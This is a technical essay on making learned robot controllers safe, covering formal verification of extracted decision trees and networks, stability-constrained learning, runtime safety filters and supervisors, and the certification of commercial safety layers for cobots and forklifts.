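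Smaller changes to existing code are more reliable. For *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, which builds production systems and often adapts robot routines from old projects. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which the company could run on its own hardware, to edit routines from 75 real projects. A separate rule-based program checked the results.

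| Edit to a RAPID routine | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Change an argument, such as the speed | About 99% |
| Add an offset to a position | About 91% |
| Reverse the whole movement | About 77% to 83% |

The offset result depended on giving the model several attempts. The checker could verify that a routine followed AKE's rules, but it did not run the movement on a robot. A reversed path that passes such a check may still hit a clamp that the original path avoided, so it needs a simulation and a new contact assessment.

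### How common the practice is

The evidence that factories commonly use AI to learn a task and then fix the result in code is weak. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes manufacturing robots as "mostly statically programmed". This is consistent with the practice but doesn't establish it, because engineers can write static programs without any learning. Ordinary teaching by hand is a much simpler explanation for most of these programs.

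Each documented industrial case covers only part of the process. At AKE, the language model edited real production code, but no robot learned a task. Neuromeka fixed only part of its soldering job in code and kept neural networks for the rest. Mayr and colleagues did learn a task and fix the result, but in a laboratory, on an industrial arm. *Flexible and Adaptive Manufacturing by Complementing Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Planning*, a 2023 overview of this line of research, presents the approach as a candidate for "future factories".

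The practice could be more common than these cases suggest, because a finished program may not show where its numbers came from. Without the comments in the peg program, nobody could tell whether an optimiser or a technician had chosen 1.5 mm. The tuned spiral would still count as a reactive program with adjustable parameters in Kube and colleagues' hierarchy of control methods, so a survey of installed control methods could miss the learning behind it. If manufacturers are doing this without publishing it, parameter tuning is the most likely form, because it changes a few numbers in a routine the factory already uses and the integrator can assess the result without any new method.

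## What can be proved about a frozen controller

An engineer who has extracted a program from a neural network still has to find out what the program will do. A test shows this for one situation at a time. Verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds in every situation covered by a model. For example, if an engineer could prove that a learned controller keeps the tool inside a known region, the integrator would again have a short list of places to measure contact.

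*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which searches for a single case that violates the property being checked. Falsification is easier because the search need not be exhaustive, but finding no failure does not show that none exists. A proof can show this, but only for the property and model it covers. Like a test result, it applies only to the version of the controller that the engineer checked.

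### A small proof by hand

Suppose an engineer has extracted a decision tree that sets how fast the arm pushes a peg into its hole. Its only input is the force F on the tool, in newtons, and it has three leaves, or possible outcomes. The numbers in this example are invented.

```
if F < 3:         speed = 20 mm/s
else if F < 10:   speed = 11 - F mm/s
otherwise:        speed = 0
```

To prove that the tree never commands more than 5 mm/s when the force is 5 newtons or more, the engineer only needs to check the worst case in each leaf.

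| Leaf | Forces of 5 N or more that reach it | Highest speed | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F below 3 | None | Does not apply | Yes |
| F from 3 to just under 10 | 5 N to just under 10 N | 11 − 5 = 6 mm/s | No |
| F of 10 or more | 10 N and above | 0 | Yes |

The second leaf fails because the tree commands 6 mm/s at 5 newtons. Tests at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 newtons would have missed this, because only forces from 5 to just under 6 newtons break the limit. If the engineer changes the 11 to 10, the highest speed in that leaf becomes 5 mm/s. Three checks then cover every possible force reading.

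For a larger tree, an engineer would use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. The engineer enters the tree and the negation of the property as formulas. If no values satisfy both, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. A property that extends over time, such as a limit on how much force builds up, also requires formulas for how the arm and the peg respond to each command.

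### Extracting a tree with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree small enough to verify. The network acts as a teacher. VIPER also uses the teacher's estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the teacher afterwards, and V(s) is the total if it follows the teacher from the start. The algorithm then works as follows:

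1. Run the current tree for several attempts and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state s the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all available actions.
4. Draw a new sample from the data, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
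5. Repeat from step 1 with the new tree. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in separate checks.

The first two steps are those of DAgger, with the network in place of the human demonstrator. VIPER adds the weight, which measures how much the worst possible action would reduce the expected total score. While the peg is in open space, the expected total might be 10 points, and the worst action might reduce it to 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. When the peg is tilted on the rim, the worst action might jam it and reduce the total from 10 to 2, so the weight is 8. VIPER would sample the second state 16 times as often, so the tree would use more of its branches to choose the right action there.

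This makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on Pong, a video game like table tennis, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (branching points and leaves) matched the network's perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

They had no formulas for how the game moves, so they could not prove that this tree always wins. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action, which took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a comparable network, the verification program Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

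The stronger proofs concern simpler systems, such as a one-player version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. Another example is cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Property proved | Model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-player Pong | 31 before repair | The paddle never misses | The game's exact rules |
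| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 were enough for a perfect score | The pole stays up for ten time steps | A linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, in place | 3 | The pole returns upright after a small disturbance | A more accurate polynomial approximation |

The box in the one-player game is 20 units high, and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether a ball starting in the upper half could fail to return there within 40 steps. If it always returns, the same reasoning applies to the next trip, so the paddle never misses.

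The 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a branch to the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. The solver proved each fixed version correct, and every check took about 5 seconds or less. The original network did not fail in this case, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

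In cart-pole, both the network and its tree had perfect scores, but neither was stable. The score measured whether the pole stayed up, and a pole can wobble forever without falling. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to use a classical controller as the teacher instead of the network.

### Extracting a program from a sketch

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracts short programs instead of trees. An engineer first writes a "sketch", which specifies the kinds of formulas and branches a program may contain. The algorithm trains a network, then searches the permitted programs for one whose outputs are close to the network's. As in DAgger, it keeps adding situations the current program has reached to the set on which it compares the two.

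The researchers used this method to drive a simulated racing car. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets a target engine-speed reading of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. A standard feedback formula then calculates the acceleration from the difference between the target and recent readings. A network doing the same job had three layers of 600 units, plus some smaller ones.

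| Measure | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54 s | 62 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 110 s | 159 s |
| Spread of steering commands, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Distance before a crash on the harder track, with two key sensors blocked at a 50% rate | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| New tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program was 13% slower than the network on one track and 45% slower on the other, but it steered more smoothly and performed far better on new tracks and with missing readings. Verma and colleagues suggest that the sketch helps by keeping the program from fitting peculiarities of the training track. Without a sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a race. The engineer therefore has to know roughly what a good controller looks like before the search begins, which is easier for steering a car than for folding a bag into a box.

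Verma and colleagues proved two modest results about the acceleration command. For all normal sensor readings, the command stays between about −55 and 53, though they acknowledge that this bound is not very useful because the simulator limits the commands anyway. The command also changes little when the engine-speed readings are nearly constant. Neither result shows that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track.

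### Extracted controllers on robot arms

This method is harder to apply to robot arms than to games, because an arm needs a continuous command for every joint or direction, while Pong has only three actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER among the methods that work only with discrete actions. Bastani and colleagues did extract a tree with continuous outputs for a simulated running robot, but it needed 9,757 nodes and they reported no proof for it. The tree scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

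A person can follow any single decision through such a tree but cannot keep the whole tree in mind. The more recent trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) are also large, with about 1,800 to 4,200 branching points per agent, though that paper studies groups of communicating agents rather than arms.

Some of that size may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not produce the best trade-off between size and performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) try to simplify a tree after extraction. They edit the tree, run the edited policy and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the policy is not meaningfully worse. But the test measures only performance, so an engineer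 who had proved something about the original tree would have to prove it again for the pruned one.

Since 2025, most work on real arms has instead used large pretrained models to write the program. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a language model writes a program for a Franka arm, and a person corrects it in ordinary language. The resulting programs outperformed leading VLA models on long tasks, including folding cloth. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) reports that a model trained only on synthetic examples produced behaviour trees that worked on different real arms.

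*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to define a task's goals, success conditions and rewards, then trains a policy with them. The policies averaged 82% success across nine tasks and transferred from simulation to real Franka and Kinova arms without further training. But a learned policy still controls the arm, so a proof about the program would not cover the arm's motion.

These results concern task success, readability and transfer. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) does describe generated robot programs as moving towards code that can be verified. However, there seems to be no published case of engineers extracting a controller from a network, proving a force or speed property for it and using it for a contact task on a production cobot.

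One difficulty is choosing the form of the program. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that methods like Verma and colleagues' need a carefully designed language or template, which limits what a program can express. Using a language model to write the program avoids that restriction, and the paper adds a separate numerical search to set the program's parameters instead of leaving them to the model.

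### Building stability into the learning

With extraction, the proof comes after training. An engineer can instead restrict training so that every controller it tries already has the required property. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that different learning methods provide. For reinforcement learning without a model of the robot, the entry is "none intrinsic", but a controller tuned by Bayesian optimisation can inherit properties from its structure. If an engineer has proved that a hand-written insertion routine is stable for every permitted setting, the proof also covers the setting the optimiser chooses.

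Stability usually means that a system returns to its target, or stays near it, after a disturbance. The standard way to prove it is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and falls as the system moves. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives the example of an oven. If the heater has the right constant setting, the gap between the oven's temperature and the target shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. The size of that gap is the Lyapunov function. Because it always shrinks, we know without running simulations that the oven approaches the target from any starting temperature.

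Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a robot arm that behaves like a spring with adjustable stiffness. For one direction of movement, the equation is

Hẍ + D(t)ẋ + K(t)x = f

Here x is the arm's deviation from its planned path, H its apparent mass, K its stiffness, D its damping and f any outside force. A learning algorithm can vary K during the movement to make the arm soft near a person and stiff where it needs accuracy.

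Changing the stiffness can also destabilise the arm. If someone has pushed it 5 cm off its path and the stiffness is 200 N/m, the imaginary spring holds 0.25 joules. Raising the stiffness to 800 N/m at that moment increases this to 1 joule, and the arm springs back harder. If this happens repeatedly at the wrong times, the oscillations grow. With no outside force, the arm is stable if some positive number α satisfies two conditions throughout the movement:

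D ≥ αH

K̇ + αḊ ≤ 2αK

The dots stand for rates of change. With constant damping and the value of α used in the study, 0.05 per second, the stiffness may rise by at most 10% per second.

In Kumar and Prakash's method, the algorithm chooses two quantities, s_D and s_K, instead of choosing D and K directly. The software then calculates the damping from D = αH + s_D² and the stiffness from K̇ + αḊ − 2αK = −s_K². Because a square is never negative, every choice satisfies both conditions. The algorithm can therefore try any values without producing an unstable combination, at least according to the model.

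In the main experiment, a seven-joint Franka Research 3 arm had to hand a stationery organiser to a seated person while avoiding an obstacle. The algorithm adjusted the path, represented as a dynamic movement primitive, along with the stiffness and damping. After 50 rounds of 12 simulated attempts, the researchers ran the final policy on the real arm, which completed the handover. In a comparison, they switched off the stability conditions for the part of the movement after the obstacle. The training score still improved, but the stiffness grew out of control and the arm's motion became unstable.

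The researchers also ran five other movements on the real arm. The typical error along each axis ranged from about 2 to 30 mm. They halved the permitted motor torques to imitate a weaker robot, and added a rule that scales down the stiffness and damping when a command would exceed the reduced limits. The motors reached those limits in three of the five movements without the rule and in none with it.

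An error of 30 mm would be far too large for inserting a peg, even though the movement is stable. The proof also covers only movement through free space. Kumar and Prakash call this the main limitation because it means they can't apply the method directly to tasks with a lot of contact. The proof would cover the arm's approach to the fixture but not the insertion.

They also give a theorem that the error stays bounded when the robot model is somewhat wrong. Its proof needs a safety margin larger than 2α times the highest stiffness, which would force K + αD to fall throughout the movement. But they report that the learned stiffness rises as the arm rounds the obstacle, so the theorem does not seem to cover that movement, although the two basic conditions do.

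Another approach is to train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function. Manganaris and colleagues warn that such a network is not guaranteed to have the required properties everywhere, so it needs to be verified as well.

### Verifying the network itself

An engineer may be able to skip extraction and prove a property of the frozen network itself. The usual method starts with a region of inputs and calculates limits on each layer's output from the limits on the layer before it. If everything within the final limits satisfies the property, so does the network's output for every input in the region.

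For example, a tiny network might set the insertion speed from the force F using two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, F − 4) and h₂ = max(0, F − 6). Its output is 8 − h₁ + h₂ in mm/s. The engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 8 mm/s for forces between 5 and 10 newtons.

| Range of F | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Calculated range of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 N | 1 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 11 mm/s |
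| 5 to 6 N | 1 to 2 | 0 | 6 to 7 mm/s |
| 6 to 8 N | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 8 mm/s |
| 8 to 10 N | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 mm/s |

The first row does not prove the 8 mm/s limit because the calculated speeds reach 11 mm/s, although the true range is only 6 to 7 mm/s. The calculation overestimates the range because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single force produces both. When the engineer splits the force range into three parts, the calculated speed stays within 8 mm/s in each, which proves the limit for the whole range.

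Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs creates 32 regions, and doing so for 20 inputs creates more than a million. Modern tools therefore calculate tighter limits and choose carefully where to split.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give an idea of the sizes that researchers now attempt. The competition compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems, including these:

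| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with generated images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, not of those solved, and some problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The image transformers are closer in architecture to a VLA model, but according to the organisers, their designers deliberately kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep because transformers are difficult to verify. Manganaris and colleagues find that many tools handle only fairly simple networks, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

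Many competition problems concern a single calculation by the network, but a robot policy acts many times, and each action affects the next input. To prove something about a whole insertion, the engineer has to calculate the range of possible positions and forces at every step. Any overestimate at one step widens the range at the next, so after enough steps the calculated range may be too wide to prove anything.

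Verification tools can also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and two sets of problems exist mainly to test the tools.

### What a proof leaves out

The three-leaf tree, after its correction, never commands more than 5 mm/s at 5 newtons or above. That does not limit the force on the peg, because the arm takes time to respond. Suppose the peg lands on the rim at 20 mm/s, each new command takes effect after 10 milliseconds, and the fixture has a stiffness of 50 N/mm. The force rises by 1 newton per millisecond and reaches 3 newtons after 3 milliseconds, but the arm stays at full speed until 13 milliseconds after contact. By the time it stops, the force is about 14 newtons. An engineer using this model could prove a limit of 15 newtons. The proof would still be correct for the model if the real fixture were twice as stiff, but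 the real force would reach about 24 newtons with the same tree.

El Mabsout notes that verification requires a model accurate enough to support the guarantee. Engineers can allow for error by proving the property for a range of values, such as every stiffness from 30 to 120 N/mm. This makes the proof harder, and the controller may have to move more slowly to pass. In this example, the tree would fail the 15-newton limit, so the engineer would have to lower the approach speed. The cart-pole proofs have a similar weakness because they apply to approximations of the cart's motion, not its exact equations.

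Camera input creates a larger gap. The trees for Pong received the ball's position as a number, and the three-leaf tree receives a force. If a vision network reports the hole 3 mm from its true position, a proof about the insertion program still holds, but it applies to the wrong position. To verify the camera and the controller together, an engineer needs a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce.

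The taxiing problem in the competition shows one way around this. Its designers joined the controller to a second network that generates images of the taxiway. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can make from those four inputs. It would not cover a stuck camera image, as in the tests by Suh and colleagues, unless the generator could also produce one.

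The engineer may also prove the wrong property. A tree that always commanded zero speed would satisfy the 5 mm/s limit but never insert a peg. Manganaris and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station and can comply by never leaving. An engineer can add a second property, such as "the peg reaches full depth within 9 seconds", but proving it requires a model of friction and of how pegs jam. A speed limit based on the force at the tool does not protect a worker whose shoulder is in the way of the robot's elbow. The integrator's list of hazards is therefore a better source of properties to prove than the controller's code.

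Finally, an extracted program may behave differently from the network it was extracted from. This does not weaken the proof, which applies to the program, but performance results obtained with the network do not carry over to the program. The multi-agent study measures the difference as the share of 20,000 held-out examples in which the tree chose the same action as the network. Even at 99% agreement, the tree would choose a different action in an average of two steps of a 200-step insertion, which could be harmless or could jam the peg.

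Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which this measure is completely misleading. A teacher walks along a corridor and must turn at one square to collect the largest reward. One student copies the teacher everywhere except at that square and earns nothing. Another disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches a different reward that is nearly as large. VIPER's weights are meant to avoid this problem, but the theorem behind them does not extend to decision trees, for which the researchers had to use an approximate method.

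## Keeping the policy learned and limiting it from outside

Verification tools cannot yet prove much about a policy the size of a VLA model, and a program extracted from one may lose the behaviour that made it useful. An engineer can instead leave the policy unverified and put a small verified component between it and the motors. The component either passes on or replaces each action the policy outputs. A proof about the component holds whatever the policy outputs, even after the policy is retrained.

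Cobots already have a simple version of this. When an arm reaches its monitored speed limit, the safety controller overrides the task program and applies the brakes. More elaborate versions consider the arm's position and what it could still do from there, so they can allow more movement and stop the arm less often.

### Switching to a safe controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts. An advanced controller performs the task and may be too complicated to verify. A safe controller does something much simpler, like bringing the arm to rest. A switching rule determines which controller drives the motors, and it must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed.

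Suppose a learned policy is moving a tool towards a wall at 0.3 m/s, and the arm can speed up or brake at a = 1 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 45 mm here. If a rule checks the distance every 10 milliseconds and switches from the policy to braking only when the wall is within 45 mm, it could switch too late. Between checks, the policy could accelerate to 0.31 m/s and move the tool another 3 mm, and braking from that speed takes 48 mm. The rule therefore has to switch when the wall is less than about 51 mm away.

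The engineer has to verify the brake and the rule. The calculation accounts for the policy only by using the highest acceleration the arm can produce. The engineer also needs a condition for returning control to the policy, because if it regains control as soon as the arm stops, it may drive the arm straight toward the wall again.

Schoellig and colleagues describe a closely related method called shielding, which comes from reinforcement learning. In one version, the software simulates a fixed backup policy from the state the proposed action would lead to. If the backup policy could keep the arm within its limits from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that nobody has to certify the backup policy in advance, because the software checks in every cycle whether it would work.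 But the simulation may take too long for a fast control loop, and a policy trained without regard to the limits may trigger the backup so often that the robot does its job badly.

### Choosing the nearest permitted action

A safety filter intervenes more gently than a switch. It looks for the permitted action u that is closest to the policy's proposal u_des:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to b(x_next) − b(x) ≥ −γb(x)

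Here x is the arm's current state, x_next is the state that u would lead to, and b is a barrier function, which is zero or positive wherever the arm is safe. γ is a number between 0 and 1. Schoellig and colleagues give a more general form, with a function of b in place of γb. Rearranging the condition gives b(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)b(x), so if b is not negative now, it cannot be negative at any later step.

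For the tool approaching a wall, let b be the remaining distance d, and let the filter set the speed v every Δt seconds. The next distance is d − vΔt, so the condition becomes

v ≤ γd/Δt

The tool may cover at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance d in one step. With Δt = 0.01 seconds and γ = 0.05, the limit is v ≤ 5d. The table shows what happens if the policy keeps outputting 0.3 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
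|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 60 mm | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 20 mm | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 2 mm | 0.01 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

If the policy also proposes a sideways movement, the filter doesn't change that part, and the tool slides along the wall. Peshkin and Colgate's 1996 machine behaved the same way at its software boundaries, although a person pushed it.

This proof assumes that the arm can change speed at once. From 60 mm onwards, the filter cuts the speed by 5% every 10 milliseconds, which at 0.3 m/s requires braking at 1.5 m/s². An arm that manages only 1 m/s² will fall behind the filter's commands and may hit the wall. A better barrier function subtracts the braking distance:

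b = d − v²/2a

When the tool is 30 mm from the wall and moving toward it at 0.3 m/s, the first barrier function is still positive, but this one is −15 mm. Even if the arm brakes as hard as it can, the tool will reach the wall at about 0.17 m/s.

The right function is easy to find with one direction and one wall, but not for a seven-joint arm with a load and several obstacles. Schoellig and colleagues note that a computer can instead calculate the largest safe set on a grid of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the arm. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to approximate the set. Lunardi and colleagues warn that this loses the guarantee unless, from every state in the approximate set, some action keeps the arm inside it.

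An approximation can fail this test even if every state in it is safe. Suppose the network wrongly leaves out all speeds between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. An arm travelling at 0.3 m/s must pass through those speeds to stop, so near a wall no action will pass the filter. Lunardi and colleagues propose broader types of set, some of which let the arm leave for a limited number of steps if it can then return. In this example, braking through the gap at 1 m/s² would take ten steps of 10 milliseconds. In simulations of a six-joint arm, controllers that plan ahead with such sets broke fewer limits than existing methods, and one of the controllers also ran on a real arm.

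Filters could recover much of the speed lost to a blanket limit. In the earlier example, a learned policy held to the trapped-hand limit everywhere took about three times as long as a fixed program. A filter that imposed that limit only near the fixture would remove most of the difference. But the filter would then be a safety function, because the integrator would rely on it to protect a hand. A proof that the algorithm is correct does not cover a processor crash or a stuck sensor, so the filter would also need the redundancy and fault detection that PL d usually requires.

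### Symbolic supervision of a learned motion

Researchers in Abu Dhabi and Munich have developed a method that needs no barrier function. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, start with a motion learned from demonstrations, in the form of a function that gives the tool's desired velocity at each position. A "symbolic" controller, so called because it works with a finite list of cells instead of continuous quantities, supervises that motion:

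1. A computer divides the tool's possible positions and velocities into cells, and its possible accelerations into a finite list.
2. For each cell and acceleration, it calculates every cell the tool could occupy at the next decision, allowing for a bounded disturbance.
3. It starts from the goal cells and repeatedly adds any safe cell from which some acceleration is certain to lead into the cells already collected. The result is the "winning set".
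4. While the robot runs, the supervisor predicts where the learned motion's next command could take the tool. If every possible cell is in the winning set, the command goes ahead. If not, the supervisor picks an acceleration from the stored list that stays close to the learned path and velocity.

The third step guarantees more than a barrier function does. A tool that stops forever in front of an obstacle satisfies a barrier condition, but it is in the winning set only if it can still reach the goal.

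The drawback is that the method needs a large table. A tool moving in a plane has two positions and two velocities, so splitting each quantity into 50 divisions gives 6.25 million cells. Movement in three dimensions gives about 16 billion. Modelling all seven joints of an arm would need about 6 × 10²³ cells, so the method follows only the tool.

Kumar and colleagues tested the supervisor on a simulated Franka FR3 arm tracing handwriting shapes. They ran 300 trials, combining ten shapes, three ways of learning each shape and ten starting points. Fixed obstacles, pushes or both disturbed all but 17 of the trials. The baseline was a published filter that combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function.

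| Measure | Symbolic supervisor | Baseline filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Trials with a collision | 0% | 18.0% |
| Trials that exceeded the acceleration limit | 0% | 43.3% |
| Rate of return to the learned path | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Average time to the goal, successful trials | 23.3 s | 24.5 s |
| Variation in acceleration, successful trials | 0.249 m/s² | 0.020 m/s² |

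The comparison somewhat favors the supervisor. The baseline is not designed to return to the learned path, and the researchers kept the settings from its original paper. They also let it relax its barrier condition, with a penalty, to avoid situations with no permitted action, so its 54 collisions do not show that a strict barrier condition fails. The supervisor's motion was much jerkier, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the coarse list of accelerations.

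The supervisor still failed in 13 trials, mostly because time ran out or a joint reached its limit. Twelve of those trials involved motions learned by a neural network. The table contains nothing about the joints, so a joint can reach its limit, and the guarantee covers the tool, with a margin for its size, but not the robot's elbow, which could still hit a worker's shoulder.

A real Franka FR3 arm followed a C-shaped motion while a person pushed it off course by hand. In one version, it also avoided a virtual moving obstacle. The reported runs ended about 9 mm from the goal, within the 10 mm tolerance. The arm recovered from the pushes, but inserting a peg with 0.2 mm of clearance would need a far more precise controller for the final approach.

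Kumar and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the model of the workspace matches the real one and the difference between the commanded and actual acceleration stays within the assumed disturbance. Contact quickly uses up that allowance. For an arm with an apparent mass of 5 kg, a 10-newton push from a fixture changes the acceleration by 2 m/s², the largest acceleration the supervisor could command in the simulations.

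Moving obstacles add two more conditions. The computer must keep finding a winning set, and the surroundings must not change faster than it can update the table. In the real test, the robot requested an update every 400 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in that time. If the computer finds no winning set, the system may apply the learned motion's command without any guarantee. For use near people, an engineer would have to replace that default with a certified stop.

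### Moving part of certification to run time

A supervisor that checks each action changes what an assessor has to know before the robot starts work. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, anticipated this in general terms in *Runtime Certification?* (2008), where he observes that conventional certification requires the software, its surroundings and the evidence about them to be in their final form. Eder and colleagues found that a robot taught on the factory floor could not meet this requirement.

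*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) proposes moving some of the checks into the running system. One example is a non-critical software function that uses a critical resource. Engineers could prove in advance that the function always follows the rules for that resource, or they could write the rules as a formal model and have a tool generate a monitor from it to block any step that breaks them. In the peg cell, a rule might be that the gripper opens only when the part is fully in the hole or resting in the tray. A monitor enforcing this rule would stop a learned policy from dropping a casting in mid-air after a camera fault.

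Rushby argues that such checks could be more credible than analysis done at design time, when engineers have to anticipate every state the system might ever reach. A check made while the system is running only has to cover the states it can reach from its current one, perhaps for just the next few seconds.

But only automated calculations can move to run time. Engineers must still show at design time that each model matches the component it describes, that the models agree with one another, and that together they satisfy the safety requirements. Someone also has to decide that a dropped casting is a hazard. Rushby calls the paper a manifesto and reports no robot experiments. He describes the computation needed for a complete control strategy as "formidable".

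CSI:Cobot, a British research project, applied related ideas to cobot cells. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes the underlying method, which generates the safety controller instead of having an engineer write it. The method takes a description of the manufacturing process, a risk analysis and the relevant regulations. It then verifies possible controllers against correctness criteria and selects one using chosen quality measures. The selected controller detects hazards, moves the process to a safe state and, in some circumstances, resumes work.

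If a cell has three hazards, for example, and the controller could respond to each by stopping, slowing, retreating or sounding a warning, there are 4³, or 64, possible controllers. For each one, a program called a probabilistic model checker uses a model of the cell to calculate figures such as the probability that a worker's entry ends in contact. The engineer rejects the controllers that exceed the permitted probability and chooses the remaining one that loses the least production time. The result depends on the probabilities in the model, such as how often the scanner misses a person.

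James Law of Sheffield Robotics led the project. The University of York's *Digital twins for safety* says the project opened the way to removing some safety barriers, though York researchers took part in the work. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a cell, in which engineers can test a safety controller without putting a worker in the robot's path. A learned policy would complicate the method because it may not follow the steps in the process description. The model would have to allow for anything the policy could do in each state, so fewer controllers would pass.

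### What commercial safety layers have certified

Companies now sell parts of this arrangement. Mantis Robotics' certificates for the MR-1 cover the arm and its safety functions. A customer could run a learned policy under those functions, but the certificates don't cover the policy, the tool or the finished cell.

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics has a wider scope but, so far, a less complete set of certificates. It combines the IGX Thor computer, the Halos Core operating system and example safety applications. One part of the computer's chip, the "safety island", has its own power, clock and connections, so a fault in the AI software should not disable it. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, a reliability grade from the general functional safety standard IEC 61508. This grade is stricter than the one usually treated as equivalent to PL d. "Capable" means that a designer could use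 the island in a SIL 3 system, but the system would still need its own assessment.

| Part | Assessment reported in June 2026 | Still outside that assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core | TÜV SÜD inspection for ISO 26262, a standard for cars | Use in a particular robot |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection | TÜV Rheinland inspection for certification readiness, in progress | Final certification |
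| Trailer-loading application | TÜV Rheinland inspection of the safety concept | A customer's finished installation |
| Agility's humanoid robot, Digit | Planned inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory | Final certification by another body |

NVIDIA calls Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards" in its technical post but refers to an inspection in its press release, NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA also runs the laboratory that inspects its partners' products and awards the label "Halos Certified". The American body ANAB has accredited the laboratory, but partners still have to take the laboratory's report to an independent certification body for approval of the complete system. None of these assessments covers a learned policy that performs a task.

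The trailer-loading application shows how NVIDIA intends the layer to work. An autonomous forklift's own sensors may register the walls of a trailer as obstacles and keep stopping it. Cameras in the building watch the loading area, and a neural network tracks people and vehicles. If nobody is in the area and the forklift is inside the trailer, a small state machine on the safety island mutes the forklift's safety system. When a worker enters, the state machine switches it back on. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, poor light and unfamiliar images, and also switches the safety system back on if it detects any of these.

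The state machine is simple enough to inspect, as a Simplex switching rule should be, but it acts on the network's output. If the network could only add stops, missing a person would do little harm, because the forklift's own sensors would still work. In this design, a missed person could leave the forklift's protection off, so the network is part of a safety function, and the monitor for unfamiliar images has to be dependable too. NVIDIA writes that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", but it gives no detection rates or throughput figures.

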